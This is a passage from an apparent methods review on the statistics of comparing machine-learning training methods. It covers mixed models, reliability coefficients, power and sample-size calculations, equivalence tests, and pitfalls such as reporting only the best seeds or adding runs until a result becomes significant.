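A second example in the slides has the opposite outcome. Riezler and Hagmann compared a machine-translation system with versions fine-tuned on human feedback, either marked errors or corrected translations. With three seeds per method, both kinds of feedback improved translations of sentences longer than 55 words (p = 0.0003 for marked errors and 0.00000004 for corrections). When they included all 768 networks per method from a grid of four learning rates, 64 combinations of dropout settings and three seeds, none of the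 differences remained significant. In a model with only a sentence effect, more networks normally make the standard error smaller, so the average difference between the two kinds of feedback was probably close to zero across the grid.

Averages over a grid also hide differences between inputs. Hagmann and colleagues added the readability of each article and the rarity of its words to the model, along with their interactions with the method. For Rouge-2, the best R3F network gained most on easy articles with common words, which make up less than a quarter of the data. This analysis again compares two particular networks, so another pair trained with the same methods might show a different pattern.

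### Reliability coefficients

Hagmann and colleagues also summarise the variance components in one number, the reliability coefficient, which they take from psychological testing:

φ = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²_Δ)

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between test items, and σ²_Δ is the sum of the other variances, from hyperparameters, seeds, noise type and the residual. The closer the reliability is to 1, the more of the variation in scores comes from some articles being harder to summarise than others, rather than from how the network was trained or from unexplained noise. Hagmann and colleagues cite a guideline under which reliability is poor below 50%, moderate from 50% to 75%, good from 75% to 90% and excellent above 90%. R3F's reliability is therefore moderate on Rouge-1 (55.8%) and Rouge-2 (62.7%) and poor on Rouge-L (47.9%).

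The coefficient depends heavily on the test set. If the variance between articles halved, the Rouge-1 value would fall from 56% to about 39%, even though training would be just as stable. The coefficient also depends on the grid. If λ were fixed and the other variances stayed the same, the Rouge-L value would rise from 47.9% to about 67%, and its label would change from poor to moderate.

The coefficient φ rises when the articles vary more in difficulty, but this variation cancels out when two methods are compared on the same articles. A method with a high φ may still vary too much between runs for a small improvement to be visible. The standard deviation between runs is more useful here because it is in Rouge points, so it can be compared directly with the size of an improvement, and it does not change when the articles become more varied.

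### Hyperparameter optimisers on many benchmarks

*LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking* reanalyses data from a 2023 study of PriorBand, a method that uses an expert's initial guess to search for good hyperparameters. The reanalysis compares PriorBand with random search and with HyperBand, which gives more training time to promising settings but uses no expert guess. The data cover more than 30 benchmark instances with 50 seeds each. The guess supplied is good in some instances and deliberately bad in others.

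The first analysis reproduces the conclusion of Autorank, a program that compares algorithms by their ranks. The paper presents this as validation of mixed models, but the formula is `loss ~ algorithm`, an ordinary regression with no random effects. The data also appear to contain pseudoreplication. In an excerpt of eight successive records from one search, the last seven have the same loss because the search had not yet found anything better. The paper bases the degrees of freedom on the number of observations, so each repeated record would count as new evidence.

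The paper also proposes automatic checks for errors in the data. One compares models with and without a random effect of seed for each algorithm. It correctly identified the affected algorithm in artificial data where one algorithm's loss rose with the seed number, and it found no significant seed effect in the PriorBand data. The PriorBand result is some evidence against bugs, but it does not show that runs vary little, because the check detects only seeds that help or hurt an algorithm on every benchmark.

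The most useful result came from comparing the good and bad guesses on each benchmark. PriorBand should do much better with a good guess, but the analysis found no significant difference on two benchmarks. Plots from the original study show that many of the supposedly bad settings performed about as well as the good ones. The non-significant result alone would have been weak evidence of this design fault, but the plots show it directly. The original study's average included both benchmarks.

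For an overall comparison, the paper uses random intercepts for benchmark and for budget, the amount of computing a search has used. In this model, one optimiser's advantage over another is therefore the same on every benchmark, although the paper says that different benchmarks favour different optimisers. As in the worked example, leaving out this variation makes the result look too certain for a new benchmark.

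The paper also acknowledges that it has no power analysis and warns that inexperienced users may misuse flexible formulas. It recommends using basic formulas, testing each added effect and consulting a statistician about complex models. It also sensibly recommends reporting the full model. But the basic formula with only an intercept per benchmark is the most likely to give false positives when the gap varies between benchmarks, so beginners who follow the advice to use basic formulas may be worse off.

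### The order of training examples

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of ordering training examples. People and networks learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into two categories. A rule based on one feature worked for six of the bugs but failed for the other two, the exceptions. A simple-to-complex curriculum started with the six regular bugs and gradually added the exceptions, whereas the control condition mixed all eight from the start.

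Rubruck and colleagues trained one small network for each human participant, on the sequence of bugs that participant saw. This gave 207 networks in the first experiment and 1,027 in the second. The mixed model for test accuracy has fixed effects for curriculum, type of bug and their interaction. Each network has a random intercept and a random slope for type of bug. Each network learns under only one curriculum, so the network is the unit of replication, and the model correctly treats its eight scores as repeated measurements.

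In the first experiment, the simple-to-complex curriculum raised accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 points (95% interval 3.7 to 10.4) and lowered it on regular bugs by 2.4 points. In the second, networks learned a different task first, and the curriculum then raised accuracy on exceptions by 5.1 points if the first task's rule used one feature and by 1.8 points if it used two. The difference of 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.5) is consistent with the theory that a curriculum helps learners abandon a rule that is too simple.

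The fits were nearly singular. Rubruck and colleagues report standard deviations between networks of about 0.3 points for the intercept and 0.7 for the slope, compared with residual standard deviations of 7.8 and 8.7 in the two experiments. They attribute this to the networks being very similar. The printed intervals are inconsistent with such small differences between networks, which would give the benefit on exceptions in the first experiment a standard error of about 1.0 point, but the interval implies 1.7.

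The paper also reports that some networks represent the eight bugs along more dimensions than others, and a measure of this has a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy on exceptions. Perhaps the networks vary a lot on exceptions and hardly at all on regular bugs. A network with a high intercept would then also have a large slope, and the correlation between the two would be close to 1, which would make the fit nearly singular even though neither variance is small. The printed standard deviations would still be wrong, but the intervals for the curriculum effect seem to include the larger variation, so this problem does not affect the main result.

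In a follow-up analysis, Rubruck and colleagues trained each network from the first experiment again with 20 seeds and averaged the results, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the seed from that of the training sequence. The benefit on exceptions was 6.3 points, and the interval narrowed from 3.7–10.4 to 5.3–7.3. This narrowing suggests that seeds account for more than nine-tenths of the variance between networks with the same curriculum, and that the particular sequence of bugs accounts for the rest.

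Part of the benefit came from recency, because the simple-to-complex curriculum ends with many exceptions. After an extra block of mixed examples, the benefit was 4.0 points (3.2 to 4.8), and the disadvantage on regular bugs had disappeared. The benefit was positive in 34 of 35 combinations of learning rate and noise. All 1,027 networks have one hidden layer of 32 units, so the evidence for this architecture is extensive, but the experiments did not test larger ones.

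### Grammar in four language models

Mixed models can also compare networks that others have already trained. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) studied four such networks, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In each, they looked for a direction in the internal activations that controls a grammatical choice in one language, such as "is" or "are" in English. Then they changed the activations along that direction while the model processed another language, and measured how strongly its prediction switched.

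Boguraev and colleagues' mixed model relates this transfer to the grammatical distance between the two languages, the size of the language model, and their interaction. It has random intercepts for the language in which they found the direction, the language in which they tested it, and the language model. They estimated the coefficients by REML but correctly used maximum-likelihood fits for the likelihood-ratio tests, since REML likelihoods are not comparable between models with different fixed effects.

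Transfer was weaker between more distant languages at all nine sentence positions (p < 0.001 for each). This consistency makes a real relationship likely, but the p-values are probably too small because the mixed model has no random effect for language pair. The test of subject-verb agreement uses 12 languages, which form 66 pairs. Each pair has eight scores, one for each direction of transfer in each of the four models tested. If Italian and Spanish share a feature not captured by the distance measure, it may raise all eight of their scores.

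The evidence on size is much weaker, because there were only four language models, each a different size. None of the nine coefficients for size was significant. Boguraev and colleagues conclude that this refutes their hypothesis that smaller models show more transfer. Seven of the coefficients do have the opposite sign from the one the hypothesis predicts, but four models are too few to rule out an effect in either direction.

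Boguraev and colleagues also report that distance matters more in larger models, with a significant interaction at three positions. Their analysis has no random slope to let the effect of distance vary between language models. Two of the four models, for example, were designed to be multilingual, which could change how they handle distant languages regardless of size. They began with the maximal set of random effects and removed slopes until the software could fit the mixed model, leaving only intercepts. The tests of the three interactions are therefore based on hundreds of transfer scores, although the relevant sample size is four, the number of language models. None of the four has a copy trained with another seed, so the design also cannot separate the effect of size from chance in training.

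### Which sources of variance recur

Hyperparameters caused more variation than seeds in both experiments that estimated the two together. The standard deviations for hyperparameters and seeds were 4.2 and 0.6 points in *DECoVaC*, and 5.0 and 1.1 points for R3F. These results depend as much on the chosen hyperparameter ranges as on training. Without λ = 0.1, the variance due to λ might almost disappear. In the curriculum study, which fixed the hyperparameters for its main analysis, seeds caused nearly all the variation between networks with the same curriculum. The small seed variances in the first two studies are therefore not a good reason to train only once after settling the hyperparameters.

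Test items are another large source of variance when the analysis uses scores for individual items. Articles accounted for about half or more of the variance in all three Rouge scores. This matters little when comparing methods on the same articles, but it can make the share due to seeds look negligible. Seeds accounted for 0.7% of the variance in Rouge-1, which is still a standard deviation of 1.1 points, about twice the 0.57-point lead of the best R3F network.

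None of the five overall analyses estimates variation in the effect under study. *DECoVaC* has no term for variation in the optimiser's effect between sets of hyperparameters, the benchmark analysis holds the gap between optimisers constant across benchmarks, and the language-model study lets the effect of distance vary only with size. These papers therefore give no estimate of how large a method-by-architecture effect usually is, although a team planning a comparison on new architectures needs one.

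### What is missing for a reanalysis

Some omissions are easy to fix. *DECoVaC* does not state how many runs entered the model, and says only that the data will be released later. If readers knew the number of runs in each group and which groups shared hyperparameters, they could tell whether the wide intervals come from the experiment or from the analysis. Boguraev and colleagues list coefficients and significance levels but no standard errors or variance components, so readers cannot calculate an interval for the effect of model size from the printed results.

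Other gaps prevent researchers from repeating the experiment itself. The original R3F paper reported a gain of 6.1 Rouge-1 points on a second data set, of Reddit posts, but did not specify the split between training and test sets. Hagmann and colleagues had to use another split, and the best R3F network was then significantly better only on Rouge-2, and only slightly. They cannot tell how much of the original gain came from the method and how much from the split.

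Readers could have spotted most of the problems in these analyses if the papers had reported the model formula and its variance components, but these can't replace the scores. The most useful thing to publish is a table with one row per run, listing the score, method, architecture, seed and hyperparameters. For the R3F comparison, 48 rows would be enough to test the gap with runs as the unit of replication, or to test it separately for each value of λ.

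## How many runs and how many architectures a comparison needs

An experiment can be too small to detect a real difference between two methods. A team can check for this before training anything by calculating the power of its test, which is the probability of a significant result when the true gap has a particular size. The usual target is 80%, which means that one experiment in five would miss a gap of that size.

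### Runs per method

Suppose a team trains one architecture n times with each method, and single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The gap between the two means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and with many runs it is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For 80% power, the true gap must therefore be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

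Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applied this formula to language models whose scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Allowing for the t distribution adds one run in each case. Verma writes in one caption that three runs are enough to defend a 5-point gain, but rates that evidence only as "suggestive" in the table above it. The table's rating is more accurate, since three runs per method would give a power of about 16%.

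Small experiments also exaggerate the gaps they find. With a standard deviation of 5 points and five runs per method, an observed gap typically has to reach about 7.3 points to be significant. If the true gap is 2 points, a significant result will overstate it more than threefold. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* describes the same problem in research on how people combine information from different senses.

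A paired comparison needs 7.85 × s²/Δ² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. Krishnamachari rounds the constant to 8. With very few pairs, the allowance for the t distribution must be much larger. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares methods over three paired seeds, where the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30. The paper also notes that a sign test, which counts only how many pairs favour each method, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs.

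*Does the Mixer Matter?* (Kirouane, 2026) also used three paired seeds per comparison to test designs for small Greek-English language models. One design lowered the loss on Greek by about 0.01 compared with the standard one, but the paired differences in comparisons of this kind had standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.016. By the formula, detecting a true gap of 0.01 would take 12 to 21 pairs.

### Estimating the standard deviation

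The σ in the formula is the standard deviation between independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited test set. Because the number of runs needed depends on σ², reducing the variation between runs can greatly reduce that number. Storing each model weight in four bits reduced Verma's standard deviation to about a third and cut the runs needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. This is useful only if the conclusion is meant to apply to models stored that way.

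A team that has no estimate of σ can run a small pilot first. Colas and colleagues (2018) did this for two variants of a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with five seeds each. The standard deviations were 1,341 and 990 reward points, and the gap between the variants was 1,382. They calculated that five seeds per variant would detect a true gap of that size 49% of the time, and ten seeds 81%. With ten seeds per variant, they obtained p = 0.0037.

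The calculation is for a one-sided test, which looks for an advantage in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 seeds. Planning around the gap seen in the pilot is also risky, because that gap may be larger than the true gap by chance. A better target is the smallest gap that would matter to someone choosing a method.

A main experiment planned from a pilot tends to have too few runs. Colas and colleagues showed that a standard deviation estimated from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and an estimate 40% too low is not unusual. In their example, an error that large would reduce the planned number of runs from 17 to 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives.

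Simulation can also estimate power, including for tests that have no simple power formula. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a rank test with five seeds per method found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines in one noisy environment. Resampling the results from those seeds gave an estimated power to detect a 1.5-fold difference of 33% with five seeds per method, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These estimates are rough because each method contributed only five distinct values, but they show why the non-significant result was weak evidence against a difference.

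### More runs or more architectures?

For a claim about new architectures, the squared standard error of the average gap has two parts, as in the mixed model:

[var(g) + 2 × var(e)/K] / J

Here J is the number of architectures, K is the number of runs per method on each architecture, var(g) measures how much the true gap varies between architectures, and var(e) is the variance between runs. In the invented experiment, the estimates were 2.43 for var(g) and 2.25 for var(e). The table shows what other designs would achieve if those estimates were correct. Power is for a true average gap of 2 points.

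| Architectures | Runs per method on each | Total runs | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 40 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 33% |
| 4 | 10 | 80 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.78 | 2.5 | 42% |
| 8 | 5 | 80 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 0.59 | 1.2 | 90% |

Doubling the runs on each architecture hardly helps. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 0.78 points, because the average gap would still be estimated from only four architectures. Doubling the architectures instead uses the same total number of runs, but it lowers the standard error and raises the degrees of freedom from three to seven. The design in the last row uses no more runs than the original experiment. It can't separate var(g) from the noise between runs, but a t-test on the 20 gaps doesn't require that separation.

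To plan such an experiment, the team can solve for J:

J = 7.85 × [var(g) + 2 × var(e)/K] / Δ²

With five runs per method and a 2-point target, this gives seven architectures, and using the t distribution raises the number to nine. This number is very uncertain if var(g) is estimated from a small pilot. For example, the variance of the four invented gaps has a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 46, which corresponds to a range of three to about 90 architectures.

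Psychologists face the same choice between participants and trials. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, resampled data from eight large sets of reaction times, covering 19 effects, while keeping the total number of trials fixed. For most of the effects, many participants with few trials each gave more power than few participants with many trials. In the research on combining the senses, detecting a 10% difference between groups required 450 people when each was tested with one stimulus, 300 with two stimuli, and still 205 with 16.

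*Balance of power* reports the opposite for simulated measurements that follow a cycle. Power for a moderate effect was 22.5% with 30 participants tested once and 33.8% with 15 participants tested twice. The formula above cannot produce this result, because using fewer architectures for the same total number of runs never reduces the standard error. Testing each person twice may have helped because the strength of a cycle is hard to estimate from few measurements of one person, a problem that doesn't arise for a difference between two mean accuracies.

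A better reason to repeat runs on each architecture is that adding an architecture takes work, such as adapting the code and tuning the learning rate. If that work costs as much as C runs, the most precise design for a given budget has

K = √(C × var(e)/var(g))

runs per method on each architecture. With the invented variances and C = 20, K is 4.3, so five runs per cell would be close to ideal. If new architectures cost nothing extra, one run per cell is best. Repeated runs are also the only way to see how often training fails on a particular architecture.

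### Seeds, maps and repeated tests in XLand-MiniGrid

Reveron-Fonseca shows how much the number of runs needed depends on what a study measures. Agents with and without a memory learned to find a red ball in XLand-MiniGrid, a program that generates small grid worlds. Over 30 paired seeds, the agents with a memory succeeded on 84.0% of the test maps and those without one on 58.9%. Reveron-Fonseca then used the estimated variances to calculate how many paired seeds are needed to detect smaller gaps with 80% power.

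| Measure | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at the end of training | 43 | 11 | 3 |
| Average success over the whole of training | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of runs that "acquired" the task | 369 | 93 | 24 |

These numbers come from the normal approximation, which overstates power for the smallest experiments. A t-test on three pairs would detect a 20-point gap in final success only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take five pairs for that gap and about 13 for a 10-point gap.

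A 5-point gap in the average over training is not equivalent to a 5-point gap in final success, so the average may not be the most sensitive measure even though it looks like it. The two kinds of agent differed by 25.1 points in final success but only 5.8 points in the average, because both had low success rates during the first half of training. By the same formula, detecting this difference would take two seeds with final success and six or seven with the average.

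The yes-or-no verdict needs so many seeds because it discards most of the information in a learning curve. A run counts as having acquired the task if it succeeds on at least 75% of 32 maps at two checkpoints in a row. A run near that threshold can pass or fail by luck, and replaying the saved checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with a memory. Testing each checkpoint three times would reduce the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point gap from 93 to 46. For final success, it would reduce the number only from 11 to nine, because most of the variation in that measure comes from real differences between runs.

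The figure of 93 seeds also depends on how often agents learn the task. Here, 26 of the 30 runs with a memory learned it and none of the other runs did, which keeps the variance low. If half the runs of one method succeeded and the other method still always failed, the same calculation would give 196 seeds.

For a claim about new maps, the number of maps matters more than the number of seeds. With 64 test maps, estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds if the claim covers only those maps, but 178 if it covers new ones. Even unlimited seeds would leave an uncertainty of about 4.7 points for new maps. With 128 test maps, fewer than 40 seeds would be enough to estimate the gap on new maps to within 5 points.

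### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

A non-significant difference is not enough to show that a method that uses fewer resources performs as well as an established one. Verma had to withdraw a claim, based on a single seed, that four-bit storage causes no loss of quality.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the true difference between two methods is at least as large as a chosen margin, whereas the usual test's null hypothesis is that there is no difference. Before the experiment, the team sets this equivalence margin to the largest difference it would treat as negligible. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to reject the possibility that method A is better by the margin or more, and one to reject the same possibility for method B. If both tests have p below 0.05, the methods count as equivalent.

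This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because A and B cannot each beat the other by the margin, so at most one of the two tests can give a false result. Krishnamachari recommends a 95% interval, which makes the test stricter.

In the opening example with ten runs, the 90% interval for the gap is −0.6 to 4.6 points. The team could declare the methods equivalent only with a margin above 4.6 points, which few users would accept.

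Knopov and Shvai applied the test to two ways of training a type of image classifier that can also flag unfamiliar images. They compared the methods on AUROC, the probability that a network gives a higher "unfamiliar" score to an unfamiliar image than to a familiar one. With two runs per method, the means differed by 0.0056 and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the range of −0.01 to 0.01 that the margin allowed.

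The experiment had almost no chance of showing equivalence. With a standard error of about 0.008 and two degrees of freedom, the 90% interval would normally extend 0.023 on each side of the estimate, so it could fit within the margin only if the runs were unusually close together. In simulations with the same variances, experiments with two runs per method showed equivalence about 3% of the time, even though the simulated methods were identical.

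For two methods with no true difference, 80% power and a margin of δ, the number of runs per method is

n = 17.1 × σ²/δ²

The constant is slightly larger than the 15.7 for detecting a difference. With Knopov and Shvai's standard deviation of 0.0080, the formula gives 11 runs, or 12 with the t distribution. A margin of 0.005 would take 45 runs. If the true difference were 0.0056, as observed, 12 runs would give only 36% power, and 80% power would take about 42 runs.

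The figure of 12 is uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from two runs per method. Knopov and Shvai put the plausible range at four to several thousand. They therefore tested a two-stage plan on a public collection of 1,000 small image classifiers that differ only in their seeds. They used a pilot of five runs per method to set the size of the main experiment, which used new runs. With this plan, they certified equivalence in only 60% to 66% of trials, below the intended 80%. Pilots often underestimated the variance, and many included none of the rare poor runs. Using the upper end of an 80% confidence bound for the pilot variance raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

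Rare failures can also cause false claims of equivalence, because a few runs of each method may not include any failures. Knopov and Shvai advise checking the individual runs for failures before applying the test.

The same test works for claims about new architectures, with each architecture as one observation. With the invented variances and five runs per method on each architecture, showing that the average gap is within 1 point would take about 30 architectures. Even then, the gap on a single architecture could be larger than 1 point.

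### Tiny differences that become significant

Using many seeds solves the problem of low power but makes other mistakes easier, because with enough runs almost any difference is statistically significant. Jordan's fully trained networks had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, so with 1,000 runs per method, a gap of 0.013 points, or about one image in 10,000, would reach p = 0.05.

The remedy is to decide in advance how large a gap has to be to matter, then report the estimate and its interval before the p-value. Reveron-Fonseca did this in a second experiment, which tested whether the agents' memory was useful for anything other than counting time steps. An agent with a clock but no memory was 3.3 points behind the agent with a memory (95% interval 0.9 to 6.0). The difference was significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.041), but the plan required at least 15 points, so Reveron-Fonseca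 counted the hypothesis as unsupported. Because the whole interval is far below 15 points, the result is clear evidence against an effect that large, rather than just a failure to find one.

A difference can be statistically significant and still negligible. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on a language task, using 25 pretrained models. The accuracies differed by 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. The difference is significant because the interval excludes zero, but the two settings are practically equivalent because the whole interval lies within a margin of 1 point.

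### Precise answers to a narrow question

More seeds also shrink the interval around a result that may hold only for the architectures or test set in the experiment. If the team in the invented example trained 500 runs per cell and found the same means, the interval for the average gap on its four architectures would be 1.9 to 2.1 points. The interval for new architectures would still be −0.9 to 4.9, because the four gaps would vary as much as before.

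A team can avoid confusion by stating whether an interval applies only to the architectures it tested or also to new ones, and it can narrow the second kind of interval by using part of its budget to test more architectures. If all runs share a test set and the aim is to generalise to new images of the same kind, the team can account for the choice of images by resampling them or by testing each run on a fresh sample. Neither approach helps if the whole collection is unusual, for example because all its photographs come from one source. Knopov and Shvai note that only tests on several benchmarks, or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise, can address that uncertainty.

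### Reporting the best seeds

A team's best score tends to rise with the number of seeds it trains. With normally distributed scores, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty is 2.2 above. Comparing the best of fifty runs of a new method with the best of five runs of an equally good baseline will therefore favour the new method by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, which is more than 5 points at Verma's level of noise.

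Colas and colleagues mention papers that report the average of their best runs. Keeping the best five of ten runs raises the mean by about 0.7 standard deviations and makes the runs look more consistent than they are, yet to the reader the result looks like an ordinary experiment with five seeds.

The simplest protection is to fix the list of seeds before training and report every run. Reveron-Fonseca's plan included the rule for generating the seeds. Krishnamachari recommends writing down any criteria for excluding runs in advance, never basing them on the score, and reporting how many runs were excluded. A crash may also count as a result, since a method that crashes in 5% of runs looks better than it is if only completed runs are counted. A team that plans to train many networks and use the best should give both methods the same number of attempts, choose the winners on development data,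 and repeat the whole procedure several times.

Selection can also happen between seeds. Kirouane chose which designs to run on a second and third seed after seeing the first seed's results, and discloses this. In one comparison, two designs ranked in the opposite order on the first seed from the other two seeds, in both languages. If a team follows up only the designs that did well on their first seed, including that seed in the average will make them look too good. Estimating the gap from the later seeds alone removes this bias.

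The choice of measure can change which method comes out best. Verma compared four ways to stabilise training, and one had the best validation accuracy at step 40 while another reached the highest training reward over 100 steps. Verma advises choosing the main measure before the comparison starts, and preferring one based on held-out data.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Suppose a team trains ten runs per method, finds p = 0.12, adds ten more per method and tests again. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so repeated testing makes at least one false positive more likely. If the two methods are equally good and the team tests after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs per method, at least one test will be significant in about 14% of experiments. With 20 equally spaced tests the rate is about 25%, and a team that keeps adding runs and testing indefinitely will eventually get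 p below 0.05.

The team can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance. It can also use a group sequential design, with several planned tests, each stricter than a single test would be. With five equally spaced tests, requiring p below 0.016 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The maximum number of runs needed for 80% power rises by about 23%, but the experiment usually ends early if the gap is large. When an experiment ends early because of a large gap, that gap tends to be an overestimate, so the final interval should also account for the stopping rule.

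*AdaStop* (Mathieu and Della Vecchia, 2023) introduces a group sequential test for comparing several reinforcement-learning algorithms. Researchers add runs in stages and stop once they have enough information to tell the algorithms apart. The test provably limits the chance of making any false claim across all the comparisons.

Researchers who have already looked at their results can still report what they did. Reveron-Fonseca added one type of agent after seeing 46 of 80 planned runs and labelled that agent's results exploratory. Researchers can also correct for multiple tests afterwards if they know how many were run. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* found no significant differences with five seeds, then reported p below 0.002 against each of four baselines with fifteen seeds. The two rounds make eight tests, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00625, so all four differences remain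 significant.
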